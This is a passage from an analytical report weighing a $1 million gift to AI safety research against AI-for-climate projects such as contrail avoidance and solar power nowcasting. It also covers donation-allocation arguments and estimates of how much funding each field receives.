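The 62% figure may overstate the method's effect. Dispatchers said they were less likely to try it when they were busy, which is often during bad weather, and weather may itself affect contrails. Sankar and colleagues therefore also used the model's own predictions to compare each flight with the route it would otherwise have taken, and got a reduction of 49%. The reduction also covers only contrails that the satellite could see. Google's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* estimates that contrail warming from more than 80 flights in a later trial with Cathay Pacific was cut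 by roughly 40%.

The American trial avoided very little warming. Its figures imply that the flights that followed the plan avoided about 1.9 tonnes per 1,000 kilometres. If the satellite observed each of these 112 flights for 3,000 kilometres, together they avoided about 640 tonnes. The trial did provide evidence that the forecast works and that the bottleneck is getting people to use it. Dispatchers disliked plans that made a plane climb or descend mid-flight, and they couldn't see the reason for the change because the software didn't show them a side view of the humid layer.

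The main cost is fuel, since a plane that leaves its best altitude burns more. The trial found no significant difference in fuel use, but with only 112 flights it was too small to rule out a 1% increase. *The Cost of Contrail Management*, on Contrails.org's website, assumes 0.3% more fuel across the world's fleet, which comes to $732 million a year, or $19 a flight. Fuel makes up 93% of its central cost estimate, which works out at about $1.75 per tonne avoided. The Next Web's *Cathay Pacific and Google partner on AI contrail avoidance for ultra-long-haul flights* reports Google's own estimate as $5–25 per tonne.

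All of these figures are low, but they depend on how one compares the warming from a cloud that lasts a few hours with the warming from a gas that stays in the air for centuries. Sankar and colleagues averaged the warming over 100 years, and they note that researchers still disagree about the right method.

The $19 is tiny compared with an airline's other costs, but the airline gets nothing back for it, so contrail avoidance is a clear case of a useful tool without a paying customer. It does have funders, though. Google, American Airlines, Contrails.org and the software company Flightkeys ran the 2025 trial. In the next one, air traffic controllers will divert hundreds of flights over the north-eastern Atlantic during two winters, and the British government is paying more than half of the £5 million cost, according to *Google and the UK think changing flights paths could cut down on climate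 change* (McDermott, 2026).

A donor who funded that trial would mostly replace existing funding. It might be better to pay for adding contrail forecasts to the planning software that other airlines use, which Google told Newsday it wants to do next. Even then, airlines might not use the forecasts until a government requires or pays them to, and campaigning for that would be climate policy rather than AI for climate.

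### Forecasting solar power for the grid

The British solar tool, Quartz Solar, solves a problem that costs its user money. A bank of cloud can sharply cut solar power in minutes, so the operator has to keep gas plants in reserve. Open Climate Fix's *Nowcasting* explains that an operator who is confident of a sunny afternoon can schedule fewer reserve plants.

The developers trained their first models on data from 2020 and tested them on data from 2021. The average error in forecasts of national solar output up to two hours ahead fell from 650 megawatts to 233, according to NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the grid operator's final report on the project. A later model reduced it to 190. One of the older forecasts was wrong by a gigawatt on 23% of days, compared with 5% for Quartz Solar.

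There is therefore good evidence that the forecasts are accurate, but much weaker evidence that they cut emissions. NESO's criteria for the project's success included a measured change in emissions, but its final report contains only estimates. NESO re-ran past days with the new forecast and found that it could have held up to 96 megawatts less in reserve. From this it estimates savings of up to £30 million and hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Open Climate Fix had earlier estimated around 100,000 tonnes, without publishing the calculation, and now puts the figure at 300,000.

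A rough check suggests that 300,000 tonnes is on the high side. If the operator cut its reserve by 96 megawatts all year, and all the power avoided would have come from gas, which emits about 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, it would save about 340,000 tonnes a year. But 96 megawatts is the most the tool could save, and solar forecasts don't matter at night. When a reserve plant stays off, another plant has to supply the power it would have produced, and that plant may burn gas too.

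The project was cheap whichever figure is right. Extensions added £538,500 to the £1 million from NESO and Google, according to the final report, bringing the total to about £1.5 million. If the tool saves 100,000–300,000 tonnes a year, that is £5–15 per tonne over one year, or £1–3 over five. Running it costs little more. Open Climate Fix's *Solar PV Nowcasting Using Deep Learning* (2022) put the monthly bill for data at about £1,100, though that excludes computing and staff.

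But a tool that saves its user £30 million a year pays back £1.5 million in under three weeks, so a donor's money mattered only before the operator knew that the tool worked. If Google's £500,000 brought the tool forward by a year, it saved 100,000–300,000 tonnes at £2–5 per tonne. If it brought the tool forward by three months, the cost was £7–20 per tonne.

The nonprofit that has approached the donor would bring a proven idea to a new grid. Open Climate Fix publishes its code, so the nonprofit could adapt it instead of starting from scratch. The British results also make it easier to persuade the new operator to pay, which lowers the cost of the project but makes it less likely that the gift is needed. The donor could reasonably ask the operator to cover part of the cost, or to commit to taking over the tool if it meets an agreed standard.

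Open Climate Fix thinks better solar forecasts could cut global emissions by up to 50 million tonnes a year by 2030. Even that is less than 3% of the 1.8 billion tonnes that Stern and colleagues expect AI to save in the power sector. Their figure also includes wind, demand forecasts and the management of batteries and electric cars, but those would have to save far more than solar forecasting to reach it.

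### What the market leaves out

When the LSE announced the 2025 study, Stern warned that without public policy, companies may have only weak commercial incentives to apply AI in these socially useful areas. His warning applies to some areas more than others. Solar forecasting needed outside funding only until it was shown to work, but some kinds of work may never have paying customers.

Open data is one thing donors could fund. A good dataset costs a lot to assemble and almost nothing to share, so a company that pays for one either gives it to its competitors for free or keeps it closed and leaves them to repeat the work. The IEA found that only 10% of the world's electricity consumption is in places with open electricity data policies. Even the British project, which had the operator as a partner, lost five months waiting for detailed weather data and ended up using one source instead of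 two. A donor who pays for a public archive can help projects that nobody has thought of yet. That benefit is hard to measure, though, so part of the case for open data lacks the quick results that make AI for climate attractive.

Monitoring has a different problem because the people who cause the emissions may not want anyone to see them. AI can find methane leaks in satellite images, and a gas company has some reason to fix a leak because it could sell the gas it is losing. It has much less reason to pay for a public record of every leak it failed to fix. The natural buyers are regulators and campaigners, many of whom have little money.

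People in poorer countries may badly need a tool but be unable to pay for it. Stern and colleagues point out that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. Investors see clean energy projects there as risky partly because they know little about how earlier ones performed. AI could pool that information and estimate the risks better, but a bank that shares its records helps its rivals as well as itself.

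AI climate projects without paying customers can still find funders. Google's flood forecasts give people in more than 80 countries up to five days' warning, and few of those people could have paid for the service. The British government put £299,191 into another Open Climate Fix project, which forecasts the output of individual solar systems, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *State-of-the-art solar PV generation forecast for individual PV systems*. Large donors such as the Bezos Earth Fund are also active in the field.

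### Whether to wait for cheaper AI

AI prices are falling so quickly that a donor might do better to wait before giving. The energy needed for a given AI task has also recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's 2026 update.

Suppose a tool costs $1 million today and would cut a grid's emissions by 100,000 tonnes a year for ten years, after which the grid stops burning gas. Buying it now saves a million tonnes, while buying it a year later saves 900,000. But if the price halves during that year, the same $1 million pays for tools on two such grids and saves 1.8 million tonnes. In general, with N useful years left, waiting one year saves more if the cost falls by more than 1/N. The threshold is 10% in this example and a third if the tool has three useful years left.

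That assumes there is a second grid to help. If there is only one, waiting saves $500,000 but allows another 100,000 tonnes of emissions, so waiting does more good only if the donor can use the $500,000 to prevent emissions elsewhere for less than $5 a tonne.

Even a 10% fall in total cost isn't guaranteed, because projects spend only part of their money on AI. Making computing ten times cheaper cuts a project's total cost by at least 10% only if computing made up at least a ninth of that cost. The British team found that preparing data took longer than planned, and high staff turnover at the operator made communication harder. The contrail trial depended on whether dispatchers had time to look at a new kind of flight plan. Cheaper computing won't solve those problems, though AI that writes software may reduce spending on programmers.

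The effects of delay also differ between the two projects. Carbon dioxide that a gas plant emits while the donor waits adds to the atmospheric total for centuries, but a contrail disappears within hours. Delaying contrail avoidance by a year allows another year of contrail warming, but much less of that warming carries over into later decades than with carbon dioxide.

It makes sense for a donor who cares about both cost and emissions to fund data collection and trials with real users now, and to put off work that is mostly building models. A model that is expensive this year will probably be cheap in two years, but nobody can go back and measure a methane leak that no instrument recorded. Cheaper AI also makes grid operators more likely to build their own solar forecasts without help, but it doesn't make an airline more willing to spend $19 to avoid a contrail.

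## The case for funding both, or for refusing the choice

The cases for AI safety and for AI for climate both assume that the donor can move the $1 million between the two fields, and that these are the right two fields to compare. But many climate donors would never give to AI safety, and two prominent climate funds support policy and clean technology instead of AI tools. Some large funders back several causes because they don't trust any single ranking.

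### Money that can't move

Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs choose charities, runs a Climate Fund that pools donations for climate work. According to its *$178M Over Six Years*, the latest gift was $60 million from an anonymous donor who has now made large gifts three years in a row. If that donor would never have considered AI safety, what matters in practice is which climate charities get the $60 million, not whether it would do more good in AI safety.

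Johannes Ackva, who manages the fund, and Matt Lerner, the nonprofit's research director, made this argument in reply to Vasco Grilo's estimate that the fund reduces existential risk less per dollar than the best alternatives. Ackva agreed with that conclusion. When people ask him how to divide extra money or staff between climate and work on the long-term future, he tends to steer them away from climate. He said the fund aims to improve spending that isn't cause-neutral, and that he tries not to attract money that would otherwise go to something he ranks higher.

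Lerner added that Founders Pledge is cause-neutral but many of its roughly 1,700 members aren't. He argued that without its recommendations, those members' money would not have reached effective charities. He also thinks the climate grants are a fairly good way to improve the long-term future, though not the best one.

Whether an adviser should steer a climate donor to a better climate charity or argue for AI safety depends on the chance of changing the donor's mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a typical climate charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, an excellent one does 10 and the best AI safety charity does 30. Moving the donor from the typical climate charity to the excellent one adds 9 units per dollar, while winning the donor over to AI safety adds 29. If a failed attempt would leave the donor with the typical charity, the adviser should argue for AI safety only if the chance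 of success is above 9/29, or about 31%.

Lerner's reply weakens his own premise a little. He wrote that climate recommendations build trust with members and make them more open to causes such as AI risk, and that "this also works". If so, some of the money can go to other causes after all. He did not say how many members had changed their minds.

The cause-neutral donor still can't tell from this which proposal to fund, but could instead spend the $1 million on advice to other donors. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, estimates in *Top Climate Nonprofits & Giving Strategies for 2026 and Beyond* that each dollar given to its own work "unlocks" $25.90 for climate solutions. If all of that money would otherwise have gone to typical climate charities, then on the invented figures a dollar for the adviser does 233 units of good, nearly eight times as much as a dollar for AI safety.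 Even if the advice redirected only 13% of the money, the two would be about equal. But AI safety also has advisers, so the donor should compare advisers across the two causes. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises major donors and directed over $75 million in 2025.

### Dividing money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving can move its money between causes but still divides it among them. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These can be beliefs about facts, values, or how to reason when the evidence is poor. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists the four worldviews that now guide its grants: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that counts animals.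 AI safety belongs with catastrophic risk. Climate has no worldview of its own, but solar forecasting would suit a funder who wants measurable results or faster technological progress.

Coefficient Giving divides its money because the best opportunities in each area run out and because it sees no neutral way to choose between values. Investors, by contrast, hold many shares because losing everything is much worse than missing a gain. Charity has nothing like bankruptcy, so Karnofsky accepts a high chance of achieving nothing if the possible benefit is large enough.

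Karnofsky, for example, estimated that saving a year of human life costs about $100 and that giving caged hens the equivalent of one extra year of life costs about one cent. Anyone who values the two equally should think the hen campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while anyone who thinks hens don't matter should think they do none, and more data on hen welfare wouldn't settle that disagreement.

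Karnofsky also imagines people with different values making a deal before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money must spend some of it on the others' causes. He guesses that, for a large funder, ten times the money does only about twice the good. The rich person would give up about half of what they could have done for their own cause, while everyone else would gain far more. The deal binds only people with unusually large resources, so it wouldn't apply to the donor's $1 million.

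The choice between the university group's study and the nonprofit's forecasting tool also involves less conflict over values than the case of the hens. Both could save human lives, and Jones counts only people alive now in making the case for safety spending. The disagreement is mostly about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is and whether research can prevent one. There is still a disagreement about method, namely whether to act on an estimate with no data behind it.

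Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that separate pots of money, each with its own standard, lead a funder to value the same things inconsistently. Suppose a funder spends $20 million a year for two years, half on safety and half on climate. Emissions cuts cost $10 a tonne in both years, but the price of a safety project rises from $1 million in the first year to $2 million in the second. The funder pays for 15 safety projects and cuts emissions by 2 million tonnes. Spending everything on safety in the first year and everything on climate in the second would have paid for 20 projects and the same emissions cuts. The fixed split did worse because the funder implicitly valued a safety project at 100,000 tonnes in the first year and 200,000 in the second.

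A real funder can't know next year's prices, and the best projects might run out if it spent a whole year's money in one field. It could still shift some money to whichever field becomes relatively cheaper, but only if it is willing to compare the two. Coefficient Giving accepts that its approach won't maximise impact by any single standard, but considers the trade-off worthwhile.

*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* defends splitting on different grounds. In its simulations, giving to each cause in proportion to the funder's best guess of its value came closest, on average, to the ideal allocation. An allocation can come closest to the ideal on average without doing the most good. Suppose there is a 60% chance that only safety is useful and a 40% chance that only climate is. A 60/40 split has a smaller average squared error than giving everything to safety (0.24 against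 0.40), but it puts an average of only 52% of the money into the useful cause, compared with 60% when everything goes to safety.

The argument against splitting is even stronger for a small donor. As *Philanthropic diversification* summarises it, the economist Steven Landsburg argued in 1997 that if the first dollar does the most good at one charity, so does the second, and so on until the money runs out. The exception is when the gift is large enough, or the charity small enough, that giving part of the money changes where the next dollar does the most good. Coefficient Giving also thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on a single area.

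A $1 million gift is small for either field, but it is the full amount that each applicant has requested. Splitting it evenly could do less good than funding either proposal in full. The university group could perhaps run a smaller study on $500,000, but if the nonprofit can't raise the other half of its budget, its share may be wasted on a forecasting tool that doesn't work.

Some donors would still split their money because they hate the thought of their gift achieving nothing, which is a concern about their own record. A donor who worried instead about how badly things could go for the world would have a reason to lean towards AI safety, which is meant to prevent the worst outcomes.

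### AI tools against other climate gifts

Even a donor who cares only about the climate might decline to fund the solar forecast. The Climate Fund granted $38.8 million in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report*, and none of the grants it describes was for building an AI tool. The largest, $22.8 million, went through DEPLOY/US to build up right-of-centre groups that support clean energy. Another $5 million went to work on replacing boilers at Asian coal plants with cleaner heat sources, and $3.5 million kept a network of American innovation advocates together after Breakthrough Energy closed its policy programme.

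The main attraction of policy work is leverage. Ackva estimates that philanthropy makes up about 1/200th of all climate spending. If advocacy redirected 0.5% of that spending from useless projects to good ones, it would move as much money as all climate philanthropy. *Why we're deploying $3M into European climate policy* explains that for its 2026 grants, Founders Pledge looked for decisions that could go either way, where few organisations are active and a small gift can influence much larger sums. About $2.2 million of that money went to groups defending the EU's emissions trading system, which makes polluters pay for permits. The solar tool compares poorly because it directly affects only one grid and the operator might well have bought it anyway.

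Giving Green's latest round, announced in October 2026, sends $40.5 million to climate groups through 52 grants. Its strategies include cleaner steel and cement, the power sectors of India and Indonesia, carbon removal, and research and rules on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. They also include alternative proteins, the area with the largest savings in Stern and colleagues' high estimate for AI, but none of the strategies is about AI tools.

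These choices are only weak evidence against AI for climate. Neither organisation reports having compared AI tools with its grants and found them worse, and a fund that specialises in policy will naturally find policy charities. Policy gifts can also fail in ways that software doesn't, since a forecast that works in a control room can keep working after an election. Founders Pledge lists repeal as a risk, and in 2025 Congress sharply cut American support for renewables. That year, Founders Pledge paid for a $1 million campaign to protect a federal loan office for energy projects. The office survived, but the energy secretary had praised it too, so the campaign's effect is hard to judge.

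Other climate funders back AI. Bezos Earth Fund's *AI for Climate and Nature* calls the technology central to the fund's work, and in May 2025 the fund made 24 first-stage grants of $50,000 each, with larger grants to follow for up to 15 projects (Bezos Earth Fund, 2025). Climate Change AI (2026), a nonprofit that helped build the field, chose 12 projects from over 400 submissions and gave them $1.7 million in total, or about $140,000 each. The donor's $1 million would pay for seven more projects of that size. The acceptance rate of below 3% shows that many people want the money, but it is weak evidence of how good the eighth-best rejected project was, let alone how it compares with a policy campaign.

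The comparison is also uneven because AI safety is defined to include policy work and AI for climate isn't. A donor who found that AI safety beats AI for climate would have compared a whole field with a narrow part of another. A cause-neutral donor has no reason to accept that limit, and should ask a climate policy group for a third proposal before deciding. If the $1 million must go to work on AI, that restriction comes from the donor or whoever set the terms of the money, and it may greatly reduce the good the money does.

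### One funder with both priorities

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and long-time supporter of AI safety. About $29 million of the $34.33 million it allocated in 2025 went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). In 2026 it also opened a climate round, with an expected $2–4 million from Tallinn. SFF is particularly interested in uses of AI, but the round is open to all climate work, including carbon capture and policy advocacy.

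In its announcement, SFF calls AI's current effect on the environment "tiny on a global scale" but considers much larger effects, good or bad, plausible in the coming decades. It treats carbon emissions as a good place to start because they are relatively easy to measure. Its stated aims are to support a wider range of organisations and causes and to help build a compassionate future. It doesn't argue that a climate dollar does as much good as a safety dollar.

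The planned climate budget is small next to Tallinn's other giving, at about 6–12% of what he is giving in SFF's main 2026 round. Manifund reports that the main round recommended $63.13 million, with Tallinn funding $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, funding the rest. The final climate budget could be quite different from the plan, since the main round came in at more than twice the top of SFF's estimate.

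SFF gave the climate round its own panel of climate specialists, so a solar forecast never competes with an alignment study. SFF can therefore support both causes without deciding how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a safer AI system is worth, but this leaves it open to Sempere's objection.

Within the round, however, AI tools compete directly with other climate work. SFF expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November 2026, and Manifund still listed them as unpublished on 1 November. The results should give limited evidence of whether climate specialists choose AI tools over policy and clean technology when projects of each kind apply for the same money, although SFF's stated interest in AI gives the tools an advantage.

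## How much money each field already receives

Philanthropists now probably give several times as much to AI safety as to AI for climate. If private investment counts too, AI for climate receives much more, because investors put billions of dollars a year into climate companies that use AI. Climate work as a whole receives far more than either field. Nobody keeps complete accounts, though, and each total depends heavily on what its compilers included.

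### Grants for AI safety

The most complete list of AI safety funders is the bulletin from Manifund, a platform where projects publicly ask for grants. The amounts in its 1 November 2026 edition add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The next largest amounts for 2026 are $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from donors in several countries, are each expected to give $100 million.

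Most of this money is recent. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These sums exclude its biosecurity grants. Manifund's higher figure for 2025, $409 million, is the total from two of Coefficient Giving's public funds, one of which gave $85 million and covers global catastrophic risks more broadly.

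Manifund's totals probably overstate the field's growth. Five of the 13 funders show either zero or no figure for 2025. Astralis is one of them, though it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Among the eight funders with amounts for both years, giving rises about 2.5 times, compared with 3.3 times for the full list.

Several of the 2026 amounts are also guesses:

- The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it still hadn't published a list of them.
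- Longview's $200 million was a target on a recruitment page that it has since taken down. An earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin used a different method, doubling the first-half growth in a running total on Longview's website, which gives about $354 million.
- Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum, and it also covers animal welfare.
- Astralis had raised just over $60 million by August.

Some dollars are also counted twice. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants, gets part of its money from Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz's $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round may also overlap with Coefficient Giving's total.

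A more cautious count would include only $130 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $60 million from Astralis, and would hold Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels. It would leave out BlueDot, Moskovitz's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund round, and Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform that draws on several of the same donors. The total would still be about $1.4 billion, roughly two and a half times the 2025 figure.

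Researchers won't spend all of that money in 2026, because Coefficient Giving reports commitments, and some of its largest grants cover two or three years. A year with many large commitments can therefore make the field look better funded than it is, and the next year's total may fall even while grantees keep hiring.

Manifund's table also omits some funders. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave $7 million in 2025.

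A much larger omission is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). It aims to reduce developers' control over how AI evolves and to put human interests first. Some of its work may reduce the risk of catastrophe, but much of it will probably be closer to AI ethics. Counting the full commitment would add $100 million a year.

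A funder's wealth is an even worse guide to its AI safety giving. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, but that it gave only about $41 million that year. It has since approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That $1 billion covers all the foundation's causes, not just AI safety. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists one $50 million batch for 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts programmes and local journalism.

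AI safety could receive much more if AI companies' owners and staff give away part of their fortunes. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, enough to support $37–100 billion a year of spending across many causes. If 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, it would double the field's expected 2026 funding. But Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of funding depends on two companies going public.

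### Governments and AI companies

Britain's science ministry, DSIT, says it allocated £66 million to the UK AI Security Institute for 2025–26. Of the funders on Manifund's list, only Coefficient Giving gave more in 2025.

Adding the whole £27 million Alignment Project to the total would count some money twice, because the institute runs that fund and its other backers include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, both already on Manifund's list. Nobody has published how much each backer contributed. In the United States, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for research on understanding and controlling AI.

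The largest unknown is how much AI companies spend on their own safety teams. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated that four companies together spent about $32 million on them in 2023 (range $19–54 million). The estimate relies on guesses about the size of each team and the assumption that an employee costs twice their salary. The companies are much larger now, so the figure is useful mainly as an example of the method.

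More recently, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, and each costs $1 million a year including computing, the companies spend $300 million a year. I assumed both the headcount and the cost per person, and computing costs alone could make the total several times too low.

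Published research is an even less direct measure. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to sort OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's research by title. Its count gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project. The paper also warns against comparing the companies too closely, since a paper in DeepMind's index isn't equivalent to a post on a rival's front page.

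Any estimate also depends on which company work is included. Counting every safety fix customers want would give a far higher figure than counting only research on catastrophic risks.

### Grants for AI for climate

Nobody publishes a total for AI-for-climate funding, so the only way to get one is to add up the grants funders have announced.

The largest dedicated programme is the Bezos Earth Fund's AI Grand Challenge, which has a commitment of up to $100 million. The fund awarded $1.2 million in May 2025 and in October announced another $30 million for 15 teams to spend over two years (Bezos Earth Fund, 2025), leaving up to $69 million of the commitment. The programme is a small part of the fund's work. Jeff Bezos promised the fund $10 billion, of which it had paid out about $2.3 billion by April 2026, according to *Jeff Bezos pledged $10 billion for climate change* (Lake, 2026).

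The programme covers nature as well as climate, and by my count only seven of the 15 projects clearly fit the definition of AI for climate. They include charging electric cars when renewable power is plentiful, cutting methane from cattle, and forecasting weather for African farmers. Two more, on sustainable recipes and climate-resilient coral reefs, are borderline. The other six cover topics such as bird populations, illegal fishing and the genomes of endangered species. At $2 million each, the seven clear cases received $14 million, or $7 million a year.

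Other large funders combine climate with even more distant causes. Google (2026) opened a $30 million call for proposals on AI in science that covers health and crisis resilience as well as the environment. According to BriefGlance's *Beyond the AI Race* (2025), the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed $75.8 million to 149 projects using AI for the public good, but climate resilience is one of its themes alongside health and human rights.

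Grants purely for AI and climate tend to be much smaller. Climate Change AI's latest round totaled $1.7 million. Packard Foundation's *National Academy of Sciences* (2026) lists $300,000 over 21 months for a roundtable on the subject.

Based on these announcements, a year's philanthropy could total anywhere from about $9 million to about $140 million. The low figure includes only the seven Bezos projects that clearly qualify, Climate Change AI's round and a year's share of the Packard grant. The high figure includes everything in the Bezos, Google and McGovern announcements, plus up to $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's climate round. Much of that money is for birds, medicine and human rights, so the true total for these funders must be well below $140 million.

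The list surely misses some foundations, and it leaves out governments, which have paid for solar forecasting and contrail trials in Britain, and companies' own projects, such as Google's flood forecasts. Still, AI safety's $566 million in 2025 was four times the high figure for AI for climate. To close that gap, the missing philanthropists would have to give over $400 million a year without appearing among the best-known funders of AI for climate, which seems unlikely.

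### Private investment in AI for climate

Investors put far more into AI for climate than philanthropists do. CTVC's *$40.5bn and 8% uptick as power demand drives '25 investment* reports $40.5 billion of investment in climate technology in 2025, counting only publicly announced venture capital and growth equity deals. Climate Solutions News (2025), using a different count, projects $52.9 billion for the same year. If companies whose products rely on AI received 28% of the money, they raised $11–15 billion. That share is an assumption, but even half of it would be almost $6 billion using the lower total, about ten times what philanthropists gave to AI safety that year.

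Much of the money counted as investment in AI-enabled climate companies may have little to do with AI. Net Zero Insights' *How AI is unlocking climate innovation* lists grid management, electric car charging, delivery routes and crop monitoring among the main uses of AI. If a charging company raises $100 million, it may spend most of that on chargers and only a little on the software that schedules charging, but the count includes the full $100 million.

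Venture funding for climate technology has since grown quickly. ImpactAlpha's *AI power demand revives climate tech funding* (2026) puts it at $26 billion for January to June 2026, which is 55% more than in the same months of 2025. Investment rose because data centres' huge demand for electricity is drawing investors into clean power, not because AI is doing more for the climate, so it would be wrong to apply the same 28% share to this figure.

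### Climate as a whole

Foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to cut emissions in 2024, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). That was about 2.1% of philanthropic giving worldwide. Menon and Dooley (2026), in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, give a lower figure of $6 billion, apparently because they count only foundations. Their figure is up 30% on 2023 and more than double the 2020 total. Early signs are that climate giving held steady or rose again in 2025.

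Adaptation to warming is a separate and much smaller category. Philanthropic funding for it reached a record $870 million, according to Holder's *Global philanthropic funding for climate adaptation more than doubles to $870m*.

All of this giving is tiny next to commercial spending. Menon and Dooley put global investment in clean energy at $2.2 trillion in 2025, well over 100 times the highest estimate of climate philanthropy. Foundations gave $840 million to clean electricity, the best-funded climate sector. That is more than philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025, but less than half of what Manifund expects them to give to it in 2026.

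### How the ranking changes

| Field | What is counted | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Grants from 8 funders | 2025 | $566 million | Manifund |
| AI safety | Expected grants from 13 funders | 2026 | $1.85 billion | Manifund |
| AI safety | Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving |
| AI safety | Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving |
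| AI safety | Coefficient Giving's expected commitments | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving |
| AI safety | UK AI Security Institute's budget | 2025–26 | £66 million | DSIT |
| AI for climate | Bezos awards, including nature | 2025 | $31.2 million | Bezos Earth Fund |
| AI for climate | Announced philanthropy | 2025–26 | $9–140 million | Sum of announcements |
| AI for climate | Venture and growth investment | 2025 | $11–15 billion | 28% of totals from CTVC and Climate Solutions News |
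| All climate | Foundation grants to cut emissions | 2024 | $6 billion | Menon and Dooley |
| All climate | Foundation and individual gifts to cut emissions | 2024 | $11.7–18.4 billion | ClimateWorks |
| All climate | Clean-energy investment | 2025 | $2.2 trillion | Menon and Dooley |

AI for climate receives less philanthropic money than AI safety. When private investment is included, however, AI safety receives at most a fifth as much as AI for climate, even if its total includes the British institute's budget and $300 million for company safety teams as well as the 2026 grants. The claim that AI for climate "already attracts large investment" is therefore true of private investment but probably not of donations.

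The argument that AI safety is neglected dates from a time when the field had far less money. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes an estimate by 80,000 Hours that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. Manifund's total for 2025 and its forecast for 2026 are 14 and 46 times the 2019 figure, although Manifund counts a somewhat wider group of funders.

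In 2020, foundations gave roughly 60 to 300 dollars to cutting emissions for every dollar they gave to reducing AI risk. If Manifund's forecast is right and climate grants stay near their 2024 level, the ratio in 2026 will be about three to one. In that case, the 2020 figures would overstate how neglected AI safety is among foundations, relative to climate, by a factor of at least 20.

### Which total to use

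A donor comparing the two problems as wholes should count money from every source, because a safety method is equally useful whether a company or a charity pays for it. By that count, AI safety receives roughly $2 billion a year and climate receives over $2 trillion, about a thousand times as much. The tractability estimate then has to describe what a 1% rise in all clean-energy investment would achieve, which depends more on solar farms and power lines than on software.

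We can infer very little from the $2.2 trillion about whether someone else would fund the nonprofit's solar forecast. Most of that money buys equipment, and every new solar farm makes a good forecast more valuable. The relevant money is what grid operators, innovation agencies and a few foundations spend on forecasting tools. For the university group's study, it is what Coefficient Giving, the UK AI Security Institute, Schmidt Sciences and similar funders spend on alignment research. The $1.85 billion also includes grants to campaign for new AI laws, which don't reduce the need for that study.

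Supporters of AI safety sometimes compare its funding with investment in AI itself. Venture capitalists put $258.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, according to the OECD. Philanthropy for AI safety that year was about 0.2% of that amount. The ratio is a reasonable way to judge whether safety work is keeping up with the industry, but a low ratio doesn't prove that another safety grant would do much good. It might be low only because AI companies are raising money very fast.

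The choice between annual spending and the running total matters here too. Manifund's database records $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007, less than twice what Manifund expects for 2026 alone. If foundation grants for cutting emissions had always doubled every four years, as they did between 2020 and 2024, their running total would be about six times annual giving by Cotton-Barratt's formula. Comparing running totals would therefore make AI safety look about three times more neglected, relative to climate, than comparing annual grants would.

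World totals can also hide large gaps between countries. In 2024, more than 70% of foundations' climate grants to a single country or region went to the United States and Europe. Foundation giving for food and agriculture across Africa more than doubled in a year but was still less than $80 million. If the nonprofit's next grid is in Africa or India, the donor should find out what other funders spend there, because the world total mostly reflects giving in much richer places.

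## Does existing money lower the value of the next dollar?

The objection to giving more to AI for climate is that investors already put billions of dollars a year into it. They have probably paid for the most useful tools first, so a donor's money would go to less useful ones. On this view, the next dollar does more good in AI safety, where funders started later and have spent less.

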